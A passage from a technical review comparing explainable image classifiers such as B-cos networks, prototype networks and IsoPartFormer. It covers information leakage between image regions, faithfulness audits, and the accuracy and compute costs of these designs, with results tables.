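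For iFAM, the evidence is indirect. Aniraj and colleagues trained a version with a single foreground part and without the losses that shape parts. It did as well as the full model on ordinary bird photographs (90.3% against 90.1%) but worse when the birds appeared on misleading backgrounds (80.2% against 86.1%). So an unconstrained selector lets the background influence the answer, but the result doesn't show whether the influence comes from background patches included in the mask or from the mask's outline.

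Tomczyk and colleagues don't test what outlines or areas reveal in their main experiments. They do measure how much a part's evidence changes when they remove the other parts. The change is exactly 0, which suggests that they kept the parts fixed, because finding the parts again in the altered image would almost certainly have moved some boundaries.

In another measurement, painting a part in the image's mean colour left it with 5.9% of its original evidence on average. The painted part has no visible detail, so the remaining evidence must come mostly from its colour, outline and area. The outline alone therefore seems to contribute little, although it may matter more in combination with real pixels.

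Training also affects the risk. A selector can pass on a hidden code only if the classifier learns to decode it. iFAM trains both together and relies on its shaping losses to prevent this. SOP's classifier is frozen, so only the selector of group weights could learn such a code. IsoPartFormer finds its parts before it trains the classifier, so the classifier can't influence the parts, though it could still learn to use any regularities in their outlines.

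In a convincing test of IsoPartFormer, researchers would train a network on only its outlines and areas, as You and colleagues did with their masks. They would also repaint a part's surroundings, find all the parts again, and measure how much that part's credit changes.

### Lost context and lost detail

IsoPartFormer crops out the background before classifying, so it can't use habitat to identify a bird, as people do. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest this is one reason it performs worse than some other models on general objects such as ships and aircraft, which usually appear against water or sky. Whether removing the background is a drawback depends on how the model is used. Water behind a bird helps identify it in the wild, but it is also the kind of cue that misled ordinary models in iFAM's tests.

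The model also loses some context within the object. A pair term can combine the colours of the bill and the legs, but no term covers three parts at once. If a species differs from its relatives only in a particular combination of bill, legs and wing, pairs can't represent the rule exactly, by the same argument You and colleagues make about groups. Because the model centres every part separately, its equations also leave out how far apart the two parts in a pair were and how they were arranged.

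Larger regions would restore some of this context but make the explanation less detailed. IsoPartFormer gives one number for the whole wing, so a user can't tell whether the wing bars, the colour or the outline made it look like a tern's. A B-cos map could highlight the bars. BagNet and HiT can highlight smaller areas than IsoPartFormer, but a small patch often contains too little to identify anything, which is why HiT merges its tokens. The masks of Aniraj and colleagues grew under isolation for much the same reason.

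## Does the highlighted region supply the evidence?

Isolation deprives a model of some context and detail, so it is worthwhile only if the other designs really do credit regions with evidence from elsewhere, or with the wrong amount of evidence. A B-cos map traces the logit all the way back to the pixels, but its values may not show how the logit would change if part of the image were removed. It is unclear which pixels a prototype network's score came from, because the network traces the score only as far as a token.

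### Removing an input from a B-cos unit

Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 has the weight (0.6, 0.8) and receives the input (3, 4). As before, it outputs 5, of which 1.8 comes from the first input and 3.2 from the second. If we set the second input to zero, the input (3, 0) has a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the weight. The output is then 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than the 3.2 attributed to the second input.

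The extra 0.72 came out of the first input's contribution. That input is still 3, but its effective weight has dropped from 0.6 to 0.36 because the unit is less well aligned with what it now receives. The same thing happens if we remove the first input instead:

| | Contribution | Fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.8 | 2.44 |
| Second input | 3.2 | 3.92 |
| Total | 5 | 6.36 |

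The contributions at least rank the two inputs correctly here, but they don't always. With the weight (1, 0), the unit outputs 1.8, and the second input contributes 0. Yet setting that input to zero raises the output by 1.2, to 3, because the remaining input aligns perfectly with the weight.

Defenders of B-cos networks can reply that the map was never meant to predict the effect of removing an input. Böhle and colleagues say that the matrix W(x) "faithfully summarises" the network's computations on the input x. On the input (3, 4), the unit did add 1.8 and 3.2. The input (3, 0) has a different matrix, which the first map doesn't describe. Defenders can also point out that the removal effects in the table add up to 6.36 while the output is only 5, so no map whose contributions sum to the output could match both effects. When inputs work together, removing either one also reduces the other's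 contribution, so the two losses overlap.

The reply is sound, but it limits what people can do with the map. A radiologist who reads that a shadow supplied 3.2 of 5 points will probably want to know whether the diagnosis would change without the shadow. To find out, someone has to cover the shadow in the image and run the network again. The result may still depend on the colour used to cover it, since even black pixels can contribute to a B-cos logit.

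### Prototype regions in convolutional networks

The dispute over prototype regions began before transformers were common in this field. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network's similarity scores match its users' judgments of similarity. They tested this on CUB-200.

In one experiment, researchers took a new photograph in which a network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They added noise too faint to see, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, until the network matched the prototype to the bird's stomach instead. The network still classified the species correctly. The researchers then tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place in each of 200 correctly classified images. They succeeded for 99.5% of the images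 with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint artefacts. One network identified about 80% of the test birds when the researchers also compressed the test photographs of those species, but only 45% when they used the original photographs. It had evidently learned to use the artefacts, yet its explanations still showed parts of birds. The highlighted region may well have supplied the evidence in this case, but it misleads the user because the evidence isn't the bird part they see there.

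In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the step that enlarges a coarse similarity grid into a picture. They studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They blackened up to 2% of an image's pixels, starting with those ranked highest in the picture, and measured the average share of the prototype's similarity score that remained. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes the share was 0.98, hardly better than the 0.99 for random pixels. It fell to 0.78 when they chose the pixels with a version of LRP adapted to prototypes. ProtoPNet's pictures did much better than random with one common backbone (0.39 against 0.77), but the LRP version was again better, at 0.31.

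Such errors can make a network look biased when it isn't. In ProtoTree, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images appeared to lie almost entirely on the background. With the LRP visualization, both figures dropped to 0.5%. So if a prototype seems to match a branch instead of the bird, the visualization may be wrong. LRP is itself a post-hoc method, so its role in finding this error somewhat weakens the case against such methods.

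Pixels outside a highlighted box may still affect the score, even when the box is well drawn. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that any edit outside the highlighted area can cause. It is zero for a region-faithful score. To estimate it, they searched for edits outside the box that lowered the similarity as much as possible. In one example, the score fell by 75%. Of the four convolutional designs they compared, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures and TesNet the least, perhaps because TesNet projects tokens onto its prototypes, while ProtoPNet measures the distance between them.

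Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to resist such edits. They passed each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted area hidden, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. This training, combined with random masking of the training images, made all four designs more stable.

The search for the most damaging edit shows that pixels outside the highlighted region can change a score, but not how much they matter in an ordinary photograph. ProtoPNet and TesNet did better with a backbone whose units each see a smaller area of the image. This suggests that vision transformers may do worse, because every token can draw on the whole image from the first block.

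### Predicting leg colour from the head

Aniraj and colleagues measured this mixing directly in their 2026 study of metonymy, their name for features at one part that stand for the whole object. They divided each photograph into parts and kept the pretrained transformer frozen. For each part, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all the parts, such as bill shape or wing colour, from that part's features alone. If tokens were local, the head's features should predict the bill well and the legs badly. The study's measure is the difference:

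part specificity = score from the matching parts − score from the other parts

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

Low part specificity doesn't prove leakage, because birds with yellow bills may also tend to have yellow legs. Aniraj and colleagues therefore ran the test both with late masking, which lets in information from other parts, and with early masking, which isolates each part inside the transformer. Real correlations between bills and legs are present in both versions, so the difference in part specificity between them measures leakage.

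| Pretrained model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part is almost as informative as the right one. Isolation has the largest effect on faces, probably because attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are less related than the colours of a bird's head and wings. Models designed to keep their features local also leaked information. MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches, is a partial exception, since isolation hardly changed its result on birds.

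Aniraj and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where leakage could hide a serious error. For example, a classifier might detect a disease from a drainage tube while its explanation highlights the lung. They measured how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had outlined for it. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, isolation raised this rate from 0.53 to 0.62.

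A version trained from start to finish with isolated parts reached 0.76, compared with 0.58 for a single-stage model. This bigger improvement is harder to interpret because the measure counts any overlap, however small, and the 0.76 version also drew larger parts. A variant with equally strict isolation, but without the soft gradients that help masks grow, scored only 0.56.

The linear classifiers show that leaked information is present in the tokens, but a model might not depend on it. The study's own model did for faces, where its attribute score fell from 72.0 to 63.5 when it had to rely on isolated parts. On birds, the score fell only from 34.7 to 34.2. Adding back the whole-image prediction raised both scores above their original levels, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users needn't choose between accuracy and local reasoning. But the combined prediction again includes evidence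 that no single part supplied.

Information also spreads from the object to the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) examines an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet and scores each patch by how strongly its features relate to the class token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were background. Removing up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper attributes this to the background tokens having absorbed information about the object. A heatmap of the scores would therefore highlight patches that the network doesn't need.

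*SAP-ViT* (2026), a design for medical images, predicts by adding up evidence from the final patch tokens. Because each of these tokens already mixes information from different patches, the paper describes its map over the original image as only an approximate association between evidence and patches.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues went further and measured how much finished classifiers depend on leakage. Their audit has two procedures:

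1. Take a trained model and encode each region it reports as evidence with no other patches present, as IsoPartFormer does with its parts. The weights stay the same.
2. Retrain the model's last blocks and its classification head under the same restriction, to see how much of the lost accuracy the design can recover.

The model still gets to use all its regions, but they can no longer exchange information. On CUB-200, where guessing would get 0.5% right, the accuracies were:

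| Model | Transformer | As trained | Isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| Sum-of-Parts | ViT-B | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

PDiscoFormer lost 33 points and regained 29 after retraining, so it had been relying on leakage that it mostly didn't need. ProtoPFormer lost 48 points and regained only 7. Sum-of-Parts, which already encodes its groups separately, lost little and ended up better than it started, probably because retraining also adapted its classifier to masked images.

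The audit then measures leakage in the pixels themselves. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that a model reports for region n of image x. Let x_n be the image with every *other* region painted over, and x₋n the image with only region n painted over. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |e_n(x₋n)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

where the sums run over all regions. Suppose a model credits a bird's head with 4 points and its wing with 2. If the head gets 3 points when only the head is visible, and the wing gets 2.5 when only the wing is visible, the conflation is (1 + 0.5)/6 = 25%. If the head still gets 3.5 points after someone paints over it, and the wing 1.5, the model has retained 5/6 = 83% of its evidence.

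Tomczyk and colleagues calculated both measures on 200 test images. They also ranked the parts of each image by their reported contributions and by how much removing each part changed the result, then computed the rank correlation between the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first two columns below are for regions painted in the mean colour.

| Model | Conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) | Correlation with removal effects |
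|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7 | 85.6 | 0.23 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 1.7 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

Blur and noise changed some of the numbers considerably. With blur, for instance, PDiscoFormer's conflation halved and its retained evidence rose to 108%. But in every case, the part and prototype models kept most of a part's evidence after the part was removed.

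However, some of the retained evidence may not be leakage. A blank patch can have a nonzero similarity score, so part of what remains may be the score of the paint itself, as with IsoPartFormer's 5.9%. The best control is a version of IsoPartFormer with full attention, which retained 86.0%. For that design at least, attention between regions accounts for nearly all of the retained evidence.

### Why ProtoViT collapsed

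ProtoViT's results look contradictory. Painting over the rest of the bird changes its evidence by less than 10%, the smallest change of any prototype model in the audit, yet isolation reduces its accuracy almost to chance.

Part of the answer may be that small changes in evidence can reverse a decision. If the right species scores 30 and a similar one 28, a 10% change in either score can reverse their order. The two tests also change the model's input differently. Painting keeps all the tokens, even if many now represent plain colour, whereas isolation removes those tokens from the sequence and leaves the class token with only one small neighbourhood of patches to summarise.

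This matters because ProtoViT subtracts the class token from every patch token. In the earlier example, subtracting the class token (1, 2) from the beak's token (3, 2) gave the feature (2, 0). Suppose that in isolation the beak's token stays the same, but the class token moves towards it, to (3, 1). The feature is now (0, 1). Its cosine with the old feature is 0, so a prototype that matched the beak perfectly no longer matches it at all.

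Ma and colleagues found that ProtoViT's accuracy drops substantially without the class token in its features, so the model depends on this comparison with the whole image. That makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would isolate the patch tokens and still subtract the class token of the full image. If accuracy recovered, most of the collapse would come from the subtraction and not from mixing between patches.

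The choice of regions also affects accuracy. ProtoViT reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the parts found by IsoPartFormer instead of its own small neighbourhoods, which they take as a sign that their procedure isn't simply breaking the model. The 0.7% figure therefore reflects how little a few patches contain as much as it reflects leakage. ProtoViT does depend on context, since 44.8% is still far below its original 82.5%, but the 82-point drop exaggerates how much.

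### Contributions that predict removal

When an explanation shows that the head contributed most, people will usually assume that hiding the head would hurt the prediction most. For the existing models, this assumption would often be wrong, because the correlation between reported and actual effects was at most 0.34. For IsoPartFormer the correlation was 0.94, although the paper's ablation table, which adds the model's components one at a time, gives 0.90 for the finished model.

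IsoPartFormer's equations partly lead us to expect a high correlation, because removing a part can change only its own term and those of the pairs that include it, provided the parts stay fixed. Tomczyk and colleagues also checked this property with a swap test, replacing one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of another species. On the datasets with closely related classes, the new part's evidence supported the donor's class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms of the other parts hardly changed.

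The ablation table helps separate the effect of isolation from that of the model's other features. Comparing parts with prototypes on a frozen transformer with full attention gave a correlation of 0.53. Isolating the parts raised it to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning the last blocks then raised the correlation to 0.90 with isolation but lowered it to 0.31 with full attention. So fine-tuning with full attention seems to make a part's tokens take in more information from the rest of the image. Even without isolation, the frozen model's correlation of 0.53 was higher than every competitor's, so its parts, its large backbone or its scoring rule must also help.

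In Sum-of-Parts, each group's score comes from the right pixels, but the explanation doesn't predict what would happen without them. Conflation was only 1.7%, and the correlation with removal effects was 0.04. A likely reason is that the groups overlap, so removing one group's pixels also damages the others that share them. The selector may then change all the weights. The B-cos unit's problem therefore also occurs in a model with hardly any leakage.

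### Objections to the audit

Tomczyk and colleagues designed both the audit and the model that performs best in it. They used the competitors' official code, and retrained each model with both its original recipe and their own, keeping the better result. But some of the baselines still look weak. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% as originally designed and 84.7% after retraining in isolation. Removing information can't explain a 34-point gain, so the original must have been poorly suited to that dataset or poorly trained for it. The CUB-200 baselines look stronger, but an audit by people with no competing model would be more convincing.

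A more basic objection is that the trained models had never seen an isolated region. A network that has always received a full grid of patches may fail on a handful of them because the input is unfamiliar, just as it may fail on a photograph full of grey squares. The drop in the "Isolated" column therefore reflects both real dependence on leaked evidence and the effect of unfamiliar input. Retraining is meant to separate the two, and for PDiscoFormer it suggests that much of the drop was recoverable.

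It does so only in part, because the earlier blocks keep the weights they learned from whole images. Model size may matter as well, since the three models that recovered least all use CaiT-XXS, a much smaller transformer than the ViT-B used by the three that recovered most. A small network may be less able to recognise a bird from separate pieces, whatever prototype method it uses. Comparing IsoPartFormer with and without isolation avoids most of these problems, because the backbone and training data are the same, but it covers only one design.

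B-cos transformers appear in the paper's accuracy comparison but not in the audit, because their explanations aren't organised into parts. The pixel measures could still be applied to them by adding up the contributions inside each part, painting over everything else, and seeing how much the sums change. The sums would almost certainly change, since both the cosine factors and the attention weights depend on the rest of the image. It is an open question whether they would change by 2%, like those of Sum-of-Parts, or by 40%, like PDiscoFormer's.

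## How much accuracy do these designs give up?

How much accuracy these designs give up depends on the baseline. On ImageNet, a B-cos version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classifies 75.9% of the validation images correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same training gets 76.1%, so B-cos seems to lose 0.2 points. The gap is 5 points against a publicly available ResNet-50 that trained for longer, on more heavily altered images, and gets 80.9%. But when Böhle and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 without bias terms, it got only 73.5%, which is 2.4 points below the B-cos version.

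All three comparisons are legitimate. Training both models the same way shows how a design affects learning. People choosing a model to deploy need a comparison with the best ordinary model available. Researchers have to add or remove one constraint at a time to find which part of a design reduces accuracy. Claims that explainable models are as accurate as ordinary ones often rest on the same-training comparison alone.

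### B-cos transformers with the same training

Böhle and colleagues trained eight B-cos transformers of different sizes and types on ImageNet for 90 epochs, and trained ordinary transformers with the same recipe. Arya and colleagues later converted those ordinary transformers into B-cos networks and fine-tuned them, a method called B-cosification. The table shows accuracy in percent. The speed-up is 90 divided by the number of fine-tuning epochs a converted model needed to match the B-cos model trained from scratch.

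| Model | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Difference | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.3 | 9.0× |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | −5.2 | 75.2 | 9.0× |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | −0.9 | 75.3 | 1.6× |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 | 75.5 | 1.4× |
| ViT-Tiny, convolutional stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | −5.3 | 72.3 | 9.0× |
| ViT-Small, convolutional stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | −1.2 | 76.0 | 2.8× |
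| ViT-Base, convolutional stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | +0.3 | 76.7 | none |
| ViT-Large, convolutional stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | −0.1 | 77.1 | none |

When trained from scratch, the smallest B-cos transformers lose a lot of accuracy and the largest lose almost none. Most of the small models' 10-point loss probably comes from the difficulty of training them from random weights in 90 epochs, rather than from a lack of capacity, since the converted ViT-Tiny reaches 69.3%. The converted model's architecture isn't quite the same, because it keeps its activation functions and doesn't fix the length of its weights.

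The near-ties between large models are weaker evidence for B-cos than they appear. The ordinary ViT-Large beats the ordinary ViT-Base by only half a point, which suggests that 90 epochs on ImageNet aren't enough to train a large transformer well. B-cos may match an ordinary large model only because both are undertrained.

Results from convolutional networks give some support to this suspicion. After the standard 90 epochs of training, the B-cos versions were 0.2 to 2.0 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. A 600-epoch recipe raised the B-cos ResNet-50 to 79.5%, but its deficit grew to 1.4 points, and two B-cos models based on the more recent ConvNeXt design fell 4.4 and 5.0 points short. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned this recipe for ordinary ConvNeXt models, and they expect similar effort to help B-cos networks. They may be right, but the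 best ordinary models owe some of their accuracy to years of tuning.

### Which constraint costs accuracy?

A B-cos network differs from an ordinary one mainly in having no bias terms and in using the exponent B. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, removing the biases seems to affect accuracy more than the exponent does. When Böhle and colleagues also removed the biases from the ordinary networks, nine of the eleven B-cos models were more accurate than their baselines, and the other two were at most 0.6 points less accurate.

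The exponent B has a smaller effect. On CIFAR-10, a simple B-cos network reached 93.5% accuracy with B = 1, 93.8% with B = 1.25, 93.2% with the usual B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. These networks computed every unit twice and kept the larger result. Without this doubling, the network with B = 2 reached 91.5%.

Fine-tuning gives different results. When Arya and colleagues converted a trained ResNet-18 using B = 2, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.2% with biases and 71.5% without them, so a network that has already learned its task can apparently do without biases. But accuracy also rose to 70.6% when B was left at 1. About half of the apparent gain from conversion therefore came from something other than the larger exponent, most likely the extra training.

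In the table above, the converted ViT-Small beats the original by 0.8 points, but it was also trained for more epochs. A fairer baseline would be the original ViT-Small after the same number of extra epochs.

The converted ViT-Small needed 10 epochs instead of 90 to match the B-cos model trained from scratch, but the ordinary model it started from had already taken 90 epochs to train. Conversion therefore saves time only if somebody has trained that model anyway. Arya and colleagues report an average speed-up of 5.2 times over all their architectures, but this average covers only the ten that matched their counterparts trained from scratch. The two largest transformers with a convolutional stem never did. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that conversion brought no speed-up for these two and say that the reasons need further study.

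### Against the strong transformers of 2025

The best B-cos transformer trained from scratch gets 77.8% on ImageNet. Maser and colleagues froze several foundation models released in 2025, trained only a linear classifier on their features, and got up to 88.6% with SigLIP2. A user who chose the B-cos model over SigLIP2 would give up almost 11 points. Much of that gap comes from model size and the billions of images used to train SigLIP2, so it is a poor measure of how B-cos units affect accuracy.

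Conversion should close the gap, since it starts from the strong model. The original B-cosification recipe didn't manage this. It already struggled with the better ResNet-50, which started at 80.9% and ended at 77.3%, whereas the weaker one went from 76.1% to 76.5%. Good starting weights gave a better final model but also a larger loss. When Maser and colleagues applied the recipe to three transformers, it lowered their accuracy by between 3.5 and almost 11 points. Their own method, which trains the converted copy to reproduce the original's features, recovered nearly all of the loss:

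| Original model | Original | B-cosification | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-Base | 81.2 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-Base | 84.2 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-Small | 78.6 | – | 77.7 |
| DINOv3 ViT-Base | 84.4 | 73.6 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-Large | 86.9 | – | 86.6 |
| SigLIP2, largest model tested | 88.6 | – | 88.4 |

The figures for the older recipe are somewhat uncertain. They come from the supplement to Maser and colleagues' paper, which lists the B-cosified DINOv3 at 73.6%, while the main paper lists it at 78.9%. The aligned model is well ahead of both figures.

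The differences were larger on other tasks. SigLIP2 can classify images without training on the classes, by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a leopard". On ImageNet, its accuracy with this method fell from 78.1% to 77.2% after alignment and to 61.0% after B-cosification. On photographs of aircraft, the largest aligned SigLIP2 model lost 3 points. DINOv3's error in estimating how far away things are rose by more than a fifth, so matching a classifier's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the features keep all their other information.

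SigLIP2's original training used about 10 billion images, but Maser and colleagues report that alignment needs only about 3 million images and 40 epochs to come close to the original accuracy. Even with 15,000 images, the aligned model reached 82.8% on ImageNet, 1.4 points below the original. As with B-cosification, this reduction in training assumes that the original model has already been trained.

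B-cos transformers now usually lose less than one percentage point of classification accuracy, provided there is a strong model to copy. However, the aligned models keep their position embeddings and any class tokens, and the image map omits the contributions of both. Nobody has shown that a B-cos transformer with a complete map can reach 88% accuracy.

### Eleven datasets with different backbones

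Tomczyk and colleagues made the broadest comparison on fine-grained tasks, testing IsoPartFormer and seven other explainable models on eleven datasets. They ran the other seven models as originally designed, so information could leak between regions if a model's design allowed it. The table shows results for four of the datasets and the mean over all eleven.

| Model | Backbone | Birds (CUB-200) | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers | Mean of 11 |
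|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 97.6 | 88.8 |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.0 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 88.5 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 89.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8 | 50.6 | 85.6 | 99.6 | 87.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B | 89.2 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| Sum-of-Parts | ViT-B | 80.5 | 60.4 | 14.6 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| B-cos | ViT-B | 75.1 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 90.6 | 83.2 |
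| IsoPartFormer | ViT-B | 90.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-g | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

The models differ in size and pretraining, so these results, which put B-cos near the bottom, are not a reliable ranking of the designs. IsoPartFormer's main version uses ViT-g, which has 40 transformer blocks, compared with 12 in ViT-B. With ViT-B, its mean falls to 93.0%, slightly below the 93.7% of Zhu and colleagues' model.

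Pretraining probably explains most of the poor B-cos results. In Maser and colleagues' tests, a B-cos ViT-B aligned with DINOv3 got 94.5% on cars, 80.0% on aircraft and 99.7% on flowers. The B-cos ViT-B in the table, an older design, got 72.7%, 59.2% and 90.6%. The testing procedures differ, but B-cos units can't account for the gaps of more than 20 points on cars and aircraft, because both models use them and are the same size. The older model also did better than every other competitor on dogs (89.2%) and PartImageNet (90.7%). Both datasets take their photographs from ImageNet, which the model had probably trained on.

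The table's most obvious omission is an ordinary classifier, fine-tuned on the same backbone with no explanation built in. Maser and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. An ordinary, frozen DINOv3 ViT-B with a linear classifier got 94.5% on cars, more than either version of IsoPartFormer, and 99.7% on flowers. On aircraft it got 80.3%, about 10 points less than IsoPartFormer with ViT-B. IsoPartFormer had the advantage of fine-tuning and of images with twice the width and height, but it builds on DINOv2, an older model than DINOv3. The top explainable models are therefore in the same range as good ordinary ones, but this comparison is too rough to measure a loss in accuracy of one or two points.

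The Sum-of-Parts figures come from Tomczyk and colleagues' own run of the method, and the 14.6% on cars suggests that something went wrong in training. As on CUB-200, retraining its last blocks on isolated groups helped, raising the mean over the eleven datasets from 77.2% to 88.6%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from freezing the classifier rather than from adding up separate groups.

### The price of isolation

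Tomczyk and colleagues avoid the problem of different backbones by training IsoPartFormer a second time with full attention between its parts. The backbone and parts stay the same, so the difference in accuracy is the price of isolation:

| Dataset and backbone | Full attention | Isolated | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ViT-B | 92.2 | 90.7 | 1.5 |
| Birds, ViT-g | 92.6 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
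| Aircraft, ViT-B | 93.5 | 90.3 | 3.2 |
| Aircraft, ViT-g | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 |
| Cars, ViT-B | 94.7 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| Cars, ViT-g | 95.0 | 93.3 | 1.7 |

These losses in accuracy are modest, but they look larger as error rates. On aircraft with ViT-B, isolation raises the share of wrong answers from 6.5% to 9.7%, or by about half. On birds with ViT-g, it raises that share by only about a tenth. Perhaps identifying an aircraft depends more on how its parts fit together than identifying a bird does, but nobody has tested this.

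Building the model one component at a time shows how each affects accuracy. On birds, a frozen ViT-g with part prototypes and full attention reached 89.9%. Isolating the parts reduced this to 89.2%. Adding terms for pairs of parts raised it to 90.0%, and fine-tuning the last blocks on isolated parts raised it to 91.9%. The pair terms helped most where single parts were ambiguous, raising accuracy from 65.4% to 68.3% on the quarter of test images where a parts-only model was least certain.

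The version with full attention still crops out the background and compares parts with prototypes, so the 0.7 to 3.2 points don't include the accuracy lost to those choices. That loss may be larger on general objects. With the same size of backbone, Zhu and colleagues' model beat IsoPartFormer by 3.5 points on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday objects, and by 2 points on STL-10, which includes ships and aeroplanes. The missing background may partly explain these gaps. Isolation can't explain the whole gap on PASCAL VOC, because Zhu and colleagues' model still got 95.5% there after retraining in isolation, compared with IsoPartFormer's 93.3%.

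The Hindered Transformer was also more accurate when neighbouring tokens could mix. Tomczyk and colleagues used eleven datasets, but none was the full ImageNet, so it is unknown how much accuracy isolating parts would lose across its 1,000 very different classes.

### Training time, extra passes and choice of model

An ordinary transformer classifies an image in one pass. Sum-of-Parts runs its classifier once for each group, up to 20 times, and also has to choose the groups. It sets the hidden patches to zero instead of removing them, so each pass takes as much computation as classifying the whole image.

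IsoPartFormer is more economical than its 6 parts and 15 pairs suggest. The parts don't overlap, so encoding each of them once through the 36 frozen blocks takes about as many token updates as encoding the whole object. Only the last four blocks repeat work. Each part passes through them once alone and five more times in pairs. If the object has N patches, the model makes

36 × N + 4 × 6 × N = 60N

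token updates, compared with 40N for an ordinary pass through 40 blocks. That is 50% more, ignoring the class and register tokens.

Attention itself can require less computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Suppose an object has 600 patches in six equal parts. Full attention compares 600² = 360,000 pairs of tokens in each head of each block, while isolated attention compares 6 × 100² = 60,000. The last four blocks make more comparisons because they process pairs of parts, but the whole network still makes about a third of the usual number. In a transformer this large, however, computing attention scores is a small part of the work, so the extra token updates affect the total more.

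The model also needs additional processing to find the object and its parts before it can classify anything. Tomczyk and colleagues then average each prediction over the image and its mirror image, which roughly doubles the computation needed for classification. For training, they save the output of the frozen blocks for every part, so only the last four blocks have to run in each of the ten epochs. This saves a lot of computation but requires storage for the tokens of every training image.

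B-cos networks need no extra passes to classify an image. Computing the explanation map takes one backward pass for each class that a user asks about, much like a gradient method. Maser and colleagues describe it as the most compute-efficient of the six explanation methods they compared. Two of the post-hoc methods needed too much compute for them to run on some of the ordinary models in their localisation test. So although post-hoc explanation requires no retraining and loses no accuracy, it can still take more compute than a B-cos network when someone needs a map for every image.

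Users of these designs also lose the freedom to use whichever pretrained model is best at the moment. A post-hoc method may need new rules for a new kind of layer, but it never requires retraining the network. A B-cos user has to convert and align each new foundation model, which is practical but requires access to its weights and a few million images. IsoPartFormer needs a backbone whose features can separate an object into consistent parts, and then has to learn the parts and the classifier again for every dataset. If a much better ordinary model appears, users of these designs have to wait for someone to rebuild it, and until then they give up the whole difference in accuracy between the old model and the new one.

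## Do built-in maps beat Grad-CAM on faithfulness tests?

Grad-CAM can explain an ordinary transformer without reducing its accuracy, so redesigning the network is worthwhile only if the built-in map is better. In the clearest direct comparison on transformers, B-cos maps beat Grad-CAM. However, Grad-CAM is a weak baseline on transformers, where attention rollout has matched or beaten it. The tests of prototype transformers described below don't include Grad-CAM.

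### The grid pointing game

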